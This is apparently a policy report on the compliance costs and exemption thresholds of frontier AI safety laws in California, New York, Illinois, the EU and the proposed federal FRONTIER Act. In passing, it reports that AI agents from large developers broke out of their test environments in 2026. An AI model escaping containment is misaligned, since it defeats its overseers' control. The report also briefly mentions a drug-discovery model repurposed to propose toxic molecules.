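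The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the rules cover their models. It also cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that may be. Outsiders are evidently unsure how much computing many models used, but a developer knows what hardware it used and for how long. A developer is more likely to need a lawyer to decide whether a licence counts as open, or whether a paid support service counts as charging for the model.

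Official guidance reduces this cost. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a free set of answers from the EU's AI Office that covers compute thresholds and responsibility for modified models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider. A start-up can rely on this guidance for everyday decisions, but an investor about to put in $50 million may still want a lawyer's opinion.

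When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them. It must also favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Appenzeller and Perault are right that compute becomes hard to attribute when several companies contribute to a model, but few exempt firms are close enough to the American threshold for this to matter.

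### What exempt firms can use for free

Disclosure laws can also save exempt firms money, because the documents that large developers publish are free to read. A start-up choosing between two models can compare their published test results without running the tests itself. If a customer asks about biological or cyber risks, the start-up can forward the original developer's transparency report and spend its time on the parts of the product it built. If this halved the work in the earlier example, the start-up would save $10,000 a year on questionnaires.

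The EU gives small firms a more direct benefit. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities, technical requirements and training data. The European Commission says providers must offer this information without waiting for a request. The main exception is open models below the systemic-risk class, but anyone can test those directly.

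A good published result for the original model may not hold once a company modifies it, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data have nothing to do with safety. The start-up could rerun a public benchmark on both versions for perhaps $2,000, at the illustrative price used earlier. It might not be able to repeat the developer's own tests, because the published summaries may leave out the method.

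Incident data will probably be less useful at first. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, and the best-known AI breakouts of 2026 fell outside the reporting rules. Because a count of incidents doesn't show how to prevent them, a start-up would learn more from the accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published voluntarily.

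## Complying in several jurisdictions at once

From January 2027, a large frontier developer that sells its models everywhere will answer to regulators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Keeping its offices out of a state won't help, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), because the state laws reach any developer whose models people in the state can use. What each extra regulator costs depends on how much of the existing paperwork the developer can reuse:

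C = F × [1 + (n − 1) × d]

F is the fixed cost of complying with one set of rules, n is the number of sets, and d is the share of F that the developer must spend again for each additional set. If one document satisfies every regulator, d is 0 and the total stays at F. If the developer can reuse nothing, d is 1 and the total is n × F. The table sets F at $300,000, the invented figure given earlier for a year's writing, legal review and filing.

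| Sets of rules | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300,000 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| 10 | $300,000 | $570,000 | $1.65 million | $3 million |
| 50 | $300,000 | $1.77 million | $7.65 million | $15 million |

Duplication multiplies the fixed cost, so it burdens the smallest covered firms most. With ten sets of rules and a d of 0.5, compliance would cost 0.3% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million and 33% for one that brings in $5 million.

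### Which differences need new work

The rules have a lot in common. CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework, at least in redacted form. They differ mainly in which models, risks and incidents they cover.

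| Difference from California | Where it applies | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days | New York, Illinois | A faster first report on the same facts |
| Ownership statement | New York, Illinois | A new form |
| Fee for the regulator's costs | New York, Illinois | A payment |
| Yearly independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | New work |
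| Risks of large-scale manipulation and to fundamental rights | EU | New tests and new parts of the framework |
| More kinds of reportable incident | EU | A new reporting procedure |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | EU | New documents |

Having to report within 72 hours instead of 15 days should add little to developers' costs, because California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents already forces them to keep people on call. The main change is that they will have to file the first report before they have finished investigating. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build one process around the strictest deadline and use it everywhere.

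New York's ownership statement lists the company's names, its addresses in the state, certain owners and its contacts, all of which a company should have on file. Cooley notes that New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write further rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", while California's law gives its agency no similar power. New York's requirements are therefore less predictable, because they could grow without a new statute.

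The EU requires more new work than either state. Its code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet the AI Act's duties. The code covers the risks in the state laws and adds manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, so the developer needs different tests and experts. The code also calls for an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

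The code's deadline for an incident report depends on the kind of harm, as CSIS sets out:

| Kind of harm | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure badly disrupted | 2 |
| Major breach of cybersecurity | 5 |
| Somebody killed | 10 |
| Damage to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

The European code's deadline for infrastructure incidents is a day shorter than New York's. The code also covers breaches that injure nobody, which the state laws mostly leave out, so developers have to classify each event under two definitions. Still, much of the European work overlaps with what developers already do. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford analysis that found a great deal of alignment between companies' published frameworks and the code's safety measures.

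This rough breakdown of a large developer's compliance costs assumes that New York and Illinois each require 60 hours of extra legal and administrative work at $500 an hour, and that the EU requires 1.5 times as much paperwork as California. For the audit and the manipulation study, it uses the illustrative prices given earlier for an audit and a human-uplift study.

| Jurisdiction | Paperwork | New substantive work |
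|---|---|---|
| California | $300,000 | None |
| New York | $30,000 | None |
| Illinois | $30,000 | $480,000 (audit) |
| EU | $150,000 | $100,000 (manipulation study) |
| Total | $510,000 | $580,000 |

On these assumptions, paperwork for the three states costs 1.2 times F, compared with a maximum of 3 times F. Adding the EU raises the cost to 1.7 times F, compared with a maximum of 4. The Illinois audit costs eight times as much as the combined extra paperwork for New York and Illinois, but it isn't duplication, since it would cost the same if no other state had a law. The regulators' fees are a better example of waste, because New York and Illinois will each pay an office to read nearly the same documents, and large developers will pay for both. If the earlier upper estimate of $200,000 to $400,000 per state is right, those fees would far exceed the cost of the extra paperwork.

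Few smaller developers would face this whole list. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations must meet the full European duties but has none under the state laws. A smaller frontier developer has to publish the basic transparency report in all three states, and a single web page should satisfy all three requirements.

### The patchwork argument

Opponents of state regulation say that fifty legislatures writing their own rules will produce a patchwork that only large companies can afford to follow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of "confusing and costly parochial AI policies" in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York, and wrote that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for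 the entire nation".

a16z makes a constitutional version of the argument. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with one another, courts can strike down a law whose costs to interstate commerce clearly outweigh its local benefits. a16z says that many state AI bills risk crossing that line, and that Congress should govern the national market while states police harmful uses within their borders.

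An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that one state's rule about how to develop a model would change the model that everyone else uses, because a laboratory can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. A farmer, by contrast, can build separate pig pens to meet California's standards. This is a serious objection to laws that dictate training methods or safeguards. It applies much less to SB 53 and its two successors, which leave those choices to the developer and so allow a laboratory to describe the same model to all three regulators.

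The main reply to the patchwork argument is that the frontier laws are converging. New York's original act differed significantly from California's by requiring a yearly audit and prohibiting developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor had not yet acted on that bill in October 2025, when CCIA, a technology trade association, published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The amendment she signed in March 2026 dropped the audit and the prohibition and copied most of California's definitions. CSIS suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills, including one in Massachusetts that uses the same thresholds.

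Developers' behaviour supports this reply. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day it passed the state's House, released a single governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements. The law firms Crowell & Moring and Cooley both think one compliance programme can serve several states, and they have no obvious reason to understate the work. OpenAI also wants Congress to adopt the common template. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

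The three current laws are therefore near the low end of the cost range, but later laws may not be. Illinois restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, also requires outside audits, and CSIS reports that it would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could meet that test, and would then need an audit for Michigan but little more than a web page for the other three states.

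### The other state AI laws

Most of the bills in Thierer's count have nothing to do with frontier models, and only three states have enacted frontier safety laws. Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* also counts more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and reports that about 11%, or roughly 110, became law. The Future of Privacy Forum found 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

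The rest cover many subjects. In March 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026) counted 726 pending bills, including these:

- A Hawaii bill would require companies that deploy AI to run risk management programmes for discrimination and cybersecurity, test their systems before and after launch, and keep records.
- A Minnesota bill would ban the use of AI to set prices from certain consumer data.
- A New Jersey bill would require companies to run AI safety tests and report the results to the state.

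Small firms are much more likely to come under laws of this kind, because they cover businesses that use AI as well as those that train it. Suppose a start-up with $4 million in revenue sells hiring software in eight states, and each state requires an assessment that costs $25,000. A single assessment that satisfied all eight states would cost 0.6% of revenue, while a separate one for each state would bring the total to $200,000, or 5%.

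R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* recognises the distinction, describing the patchwork as several separate patchworks, one of them on algorithmic pricing. It also says that some states now combine frontier rules with child-safety rules in a single bill, which could blur the line. For now, the patchwork argument is strongest for laws on the use of AI and weakest for frontier laws, even though its supporters often cite SB 53.

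### Attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, but it has so far declined to do so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea.

President Trump instead issued an executive order that December. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress clearly delegated the power.

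The most detailed federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that covers frontier models as well as subjects ranging from workforce training to international standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office lists separate definitions for frontier developers and large frontier developers, as in the state laws.

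The bipartisan draft bill would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years but left their laws on use and deployment in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society groups and unions all objected. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

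### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and, with four other sponsors, introduced a new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to a press release from Trahan's office.

The bill divides developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers, based on the whole corporate group's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier.

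| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The duties above, plus a safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The duties above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

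The bill's revenue test for large developers is $50 million over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year, which is far lower than the states' $500 million in a single year. But one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

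Once it trains a frontier model, a start-up that earns $20 million and spends $400 million on AI development each year counts as smaller under the state laws but large under the federal bill. The illustrative tests and audit would cost it $1.4 million, which is 7% of its revenue but 0.35% of its AI spending. The states would treat the supermarket group with a ten-person laboratory as large because of its grocery sales, while the federal bill would leave it in the lowest tier unless it spent $1 billion on AI.

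The federal bill is also harsher on developers in the lowest tier. The state laws let a smaller frontier developer miss a transparency report without a fine. The federal bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could in theory cost $10 million. The report might also have to include more, because *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists risk assessments among the report's required contents for all frontier developers. But the bill itself refers to assessments made under a developer's framework, which the lowest tier doesn't have to write, so it is unclear what a smaller developer would have to publish.

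The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to any frontier developer whose model was found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Such orders should be rare, but a start-up with four months of cash might run out of money before one ended.

Other provisions would help smaller firms. A developer that becomes large would have at least 90 days to publish its framework, a grace period that California and New York don't offer. The fee would cover only the cost of running the registration system. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

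The preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets. However, the clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state might argue that duties already in its law are not new. The clause does not cover whistleblower protection, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably remain in force. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption.

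For a large developer, the bill would reduce four sets of rules to two, one American and one European. By the earlier calculation, that would save about $60,000 in paperwork and perhaps several hundred thousand dollars in fees. The developer would still have to pay for the audit, which would become a national requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would save most small firms nothing, because it preserves states' power to regulate the use and deployment of AI through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law, and to protect children. The start-up selling hiring software in eight states would still need its eight assessments. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises a national standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations", but that standard would replace the state rules that are already the most uniform. Since even AEI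 favours mandated transparency, much of the remaining dispute is about which government should impose it.

As of early December 2026, no federal law has replaced the state acts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees but records no vote. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in September. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change in control but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

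## Where to draw the line for exemption

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws classify some companies differently because legislators disagree about which developers to exempt. An exemption saves a developer the cost of complying, but the public loses the information the developer would have published, and the developer may also be less cautious.

The illustrative tests and audit cost about $1.4 million, and the state laws count property damage above $1 billion as a catastrophic harm. By a rough calculation, the duties would be worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1 in 700. If a developer already tests its models and would spend only $300,000 on paperwork, the required reduction is about 1 in 3,300. Legislators have to guess whether the duties would achieve either reduction, because nobody can measure changes that small.

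A $1 billion disaster costs the public the same whatever the developer's revenue. A revenue threshold still makes sense if small companies are less likely to cause a disaster, or if the bill would stop some of them from building useful models.

### The economics of exemptions

In an early theoretical paper, *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) found that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes make some people better off than a uniform rule would, without making anyone worse off. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, also find that tiering can raise a regulation's net benefit.

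If firms never changed their behaviour, finding the right threshold would be easy. Suppose each dollar of a firm's revenue brings some expected harm to outsiders. Regulation is worth its cost for any firm with revenue above

s* = K / (h_N − h_R − k)

If compliance costs a developer a fixed $1 million, with no extra cost per dollar of revenue, and the rule cuts harm from 2 cents to 1 cent per dollar of revenue, the exemption threshold should be $100 million in revenue. At that size, the harm prevented equals the cost of compliance.

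Firms react to exemption thresholds, and *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) analyzes the effects. Suppose a firm would have $130 million in revenue under the rule, could escape it by shrinking to $100 million, and finds the two options equally profitable. The compliance cost it would save by shrinking then equals the profit it would give up. Because these amounts cancel out, shrinking affects society only through the change in harm.

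| Harm per dollar under the rule | Harm at $130 million, regulated | Harm at $100 million, exempt | Effect of shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $1.3 million | $2 million | Harm rises by $0.7 million |
| 1.8 cents | $2.34 million | $2 million | Harm falls by $0.34 million |

When firms bunch below an exemption threshold, it is not always a sign of a bad law. Society loses if a firm shrinks to avoid a rule that works well, but gains if the rule does little, because the firm then produces less of something harmful.

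Kaplow's other main result is that the best exemption threshold can be zero, however much compliance costs. Suppose a small firm makes $500,000 in profit and causes $3 million in expected harm. A $1 million compliance bill would close it and leave society $2.5 million better off, while an exemption would keep it open. Kaplow adds that lawsuits and fines deter small firms less because such firms often cannot pay them.

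In Kaplow's model, the more harm firms still cause when regulated, the stronger the case for a high exemption. A disclosure law that hardly changes what developers do should therefore exempt more of them than one that makes them much more careful.

In the model, harm grows with output, but that assumption fits AI poorly. A start-up could give away one dangerous AI model and earn nothing from it. If legislators measure the wrong thing, no threshold will separate risky developers from safe ones.

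### Six possible measures

After vetoing a broader bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics how to regulate frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises legislators to start from the law's purpose when setting thresholds. They can use revenue or headcount if they want to protect start-ups, test results if they want to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, and the number of users if they worry about disruption across society.

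The report then suggests checking how early a developer can know its own figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies similar questions to six measures. Most entries on avoidance and mistakes are inferred from how each measure works, not from observed cases.

| Measure | What it tracks | How a developer might avoid it | Smaller firms it could catch by mistake |
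|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a model and, roughly, its capabilities | Trim the run, or learn from another company's model | Start-ups with a large but harmless model |
| Training cost | The money spent on a model | Book some of the cost to other projects | Start-ups that pay high prices for rented chips |
| Revenue | The ability to pay for compliance | Delay a contract until January | Firms with high sales and thin margins |
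| AI research spending | The resources behind all of a firm's models | Relabel research as product development | Well-funded start-ups with no income |
| Measured capability | The danger itself | Choose easy tests, or test half-heartedly | Firms whose model does well on a flawed test |
| Number of users | How far any harm could spread | Count accounts differently | Start-ups with a popular but harmless product |

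Training compute does well on all three checks. Developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it with fairly standard methods, and data centre operators can sometimes confirm it. But it predicts risk poorly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for different media need very different amounts of compute, that algorithms keep getting more efficient, and that compute doesn't measure how many people use a model. Developers have also begun to use more of their compute for running models than for training them. The report concludes that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter.

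A capability threshold fits the purpose of a safety law best, but it would be awkward for small firms because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the testing requirement applied. The illustrative programme of pre-release tests costs $950,000, while estimating training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens costs nothing. A capability threshold could therefore impose the largest expense on every developer that might be near the line, including those that turned out to be exempt. The test results would also arrive too late for any duty that applies during training.

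User numbers are known only after a model is released, and nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download. Even so, the EU's AI Act lets regulators consider criteria besides compute, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to risky models that the compute threshold misses. A start-up with a modest model and many business customers could therefore end up in the class with the heaviest duties.

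Bommasani and colleagues are most sceptical of general measures of company size. Headcount would miss some of the most important developers, since even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have fairly few employees. It would also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Revenue would catch those companies too, but the state laws reduce this problem by applying the revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

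Verification may be the weakest point of the state laws. Developers publish so little about their revenue and compute that each largely decides for itself whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier New York policy on AI met with widespread "null compliance" for the same reason.

### How the thresholds moved

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Congress have tried four of the six measures.

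| Bill | Developers that would owe the main duties |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Those with a model above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models |
| California SB 53, draft of early July 2025 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations |
| California SB 53, committee version of mid-July 2025 | The same, with over $100 million in yearly revenue |
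| California SB 53, final version (September 2025) | The same, with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | California's final test |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Those above 10^26 operations that pass both a revenue test and a spending test over 36 months |

The early July draft of SB 53 had no revenue test. The bill's author argued that the companies it covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training and could afford to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test that month "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

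Because the threshold later rose to $500 million, a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue now needs only a basic transparency report. The July version would have required it to have a safety framework. On the illustrative figures, tests and an audit would have cost it about 0.5% of its revenue, which is noticeable but hardly ruinous. Legislators never published an estimate of how many companies the change would spare, and it may not have spared any.

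New York's switch helped start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold little. Kaplow's theory gives little support for the switch, because such a start-up could afford the work and its model could be as dangerous as Google's. The better argument is that one definition across several states saves everybody legal fees.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that a law should apply to a company based on the kind of company it is, rather than on whether one of its models passed a technical threshold. For example, the law could cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes a certain level, such as $1 billion.

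The argument for basing the exemption on a developer's spending has two parts. First, many of the risks come from a company's general conduct, such as how well it protects model weights or how it uses unreleased models internally, so rules about individual models fit them badly. Second, training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, as developers improve models after the initial training and let them reason for longer. A spending threshold doesn't depend on how a developer divides its computing between these stages.

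A threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending would also spare start-ups the cost of compliance, since a company that spends that much can afford lawyers. Bommasani and colleagues' objection to company-size measures only partly applies to this threshold. Spending on AI research is specific to the industry, so a retail chain with a small AI laboratory would stay exempt. However, a developer that spends little but has an unusually capable model would also be exempt.

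Anthropic proposed something similar in July 2025, in an outline for a federal transparency law. It suggested covering developers with roughly $100 million in yearly revenue or roughly $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. A company could therefore avoid the duties only by staying below both figures, whereas the FRONTIER Act exempts a company from its main duties if it stays below either one.

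The table applies five tests to three invented companies, each of which has trained one model above 10^26 operations. "Yes" means the company would owe the main duties.

| Test | Start-up: $20 million revenue, $400 million AI spending, $150 million training run | Retail group: $50 billion revenue, $90 million AI spending, nearly all on one run | Mid-sized developer: $150 million revenue, $200 million AI spending, $80 million training run |
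|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No | Yes | No |
| Original New York act | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | No | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion in yearly research spending | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (same figures for three years) | Yes | No | No |

None of the three companies gets the same result under all five tests. The $1 billion research trigger exempts all three, while the current state laws impose the full duties only on the retail group, which has the least interest in AI.

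One problem with spending thresholds is how quickly AI companies pass them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. These figures overstate research spending because they include the cost of serving customers. Still, a start-up whose AI spending quadrupled each year, from $50 million to $200 million to $800 million, would exceed the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold in its third year, when it might still have the compliance staff of a much smaller company.

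### Dangerous models from exempt developers

By contrast, the trade association CCIA argues that small entities can build risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers, and that both California's law and New York's original bill are wrong to exempt them. CCIA opposed both bills, and it represents large technology companies, which would prefer not to be the only ones regulated. But Governor Newsom, who has no such interest, made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

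DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best-known example. It reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the approximation used earlier, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek then built its R1 model on V3. Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, alongside Grok-3, which used about 140 times as much computing by Epoch AI's estimate. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore missed a model that experts placed at the frontier, though R1 was not necessarily as capable as Grok-3, let alone as dangerous.

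The state laws cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised system, such as one that designs molecules, is exempt whatever its size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to select for toxicity instead of against it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known agents. This example supports Newsom's point better than any involving chatbots, although designing a molecule is much easier than making it.

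The AI agents known to have broken out of their test environments in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all large companies. This is weak evidence that small developers are safe, because exempt developers have no duty to report incidents and outsiders watch them less closely. But the incidents do suggest that legislators were right to begin with the largest developers.

Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover a model like V3 would also cover many harmless ones. At the end of 2023, four known models had passed 10^25 operations and 19 had passed 10^24 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A threshold ten times lower would have covered almost five times as many models. The developers of the added models would also have paid proportionally more, since The Future Society estimates that the cost share at 10^24 operations is about three times as high as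 at 10^25.

The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 took a more careful approach. It would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. If poorer or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them. This would have protected small firms from a sudden expansion of the law while ensuring that someone monitored the risk. The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition.

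### Why a fixed compute threshold catches more firms

A compute threshold gets cheaper to reach every year, even if nobody changes it. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $80 million today and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. The cost after t years is

P = $80 million / 1.4^t

| Years from now | Cost of a run at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 0 | $80 million |
| 2 | $41 million |
| 5 | $15 million |
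| 8 | $5 million |

After five years, a company with one good funding round could train a frontier model as the laws define it. Meanwhile, more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, then in just over two years a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one trained with 10^26 today. The threshold would then cover ordinary models from small companies but miss newer models as capable as the ones it first targeted.

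Earlier thresholds have also come to cover many more models over time. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 operations in 2020, but developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass the current thresholds. They assume that the computing power available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of an outside forecast (3.4) and the historical trend in training (6.3). They allocate 30% to 40% of that computing power to training released models, and divide this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

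| By the end of | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast was roughly on track when Epoch AI last counted, in mid-2025. Epoch found 33 models above 10^25, close to halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). It found two models above 10^26, below the halfway point of 3.5. It also listed 22 models that might have passed 10^25, so the true count could have been well ahead of the forecast. No comparable count exists for 2026.

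Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so the result offers limited reassurance.

The earlier forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It also forecasts 10 models by that date if investment stalls and 80 if it booms, rising to 61 and 528 by 2030.

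These are counts of models, and the number of companies will grow more slowly. Epoch's 33 models came from twelve developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 81 models above 10^26 in 2028 would come from about 30 frontier developers, probably fewer, since established companies keep adding models. The states' revenue test will therefore protect more start-ups in 2028 than it does now, but start-ups that cross Europe's threshold will have no such protection.

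One remedy is to tie the threshold to the largest model in existence. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest one, with little change through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but developers would struggle to tell whether they were covered, because they would need to know how much computing their biggest rival had used, and rivals seldom publish this. A rising threshold would also exempt models that are still dangerous. If the largest training run grew from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations in a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would then be exempt, although an identical one had been covered a year before.

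California relies on a yearly review by its Department of Technology, which can propose tests based on capabilities as well as new compute and revenue thresholds. But the department can only advise, so the current thresholds will stay until legislators vote to change them. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold without a new law, so Europe can more quickly exempt small developers or bring them under its rules. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering its thresholds by regulation would reassure start-ups, but officials could not respond by lowering them if CCIA turned out to be right about small developers.

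If California changes its definitions, the New York and Illinois acts will keep the old ones until those states amend them. A start-up could then be exempt in one state and covered in the other two, and would have to pay a lawyer to work out which laws applied to it.

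## Ways to make the duty cheaper to meet

Legislators can also lower the cost for developers they decide to cover. Most of the available measures reduce paperwork, and few reduce the cost of testing, which is the larger expense for a developer that builds a serious programme. In the illustrative figures used earlier, such a developer spends $950,000 on testing and $300,000 on paperwork.

### Shorter reports for smaller firms

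The simplest way to make the duty cheaper is the one in the state laws, which let smaller frontier developers leave out the risk assessments. This saves nearly the whole cost, but the public learns almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous. No company is known to be in this group, so nobody has been able to observe either effect.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models makes concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to the Council of the EU. A company has to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a start-up that has raised €500 million but sold little can still qualify.

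The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that smaller companies can put less detail in the report they write on each systemic-risk model. They can ask the EU's AI Office for help with monitoring a model after release. They can also manage risk with fewer people. A large provider would normally have a board committee oversee its risk work, but at a smaller one a single board member may be enough.

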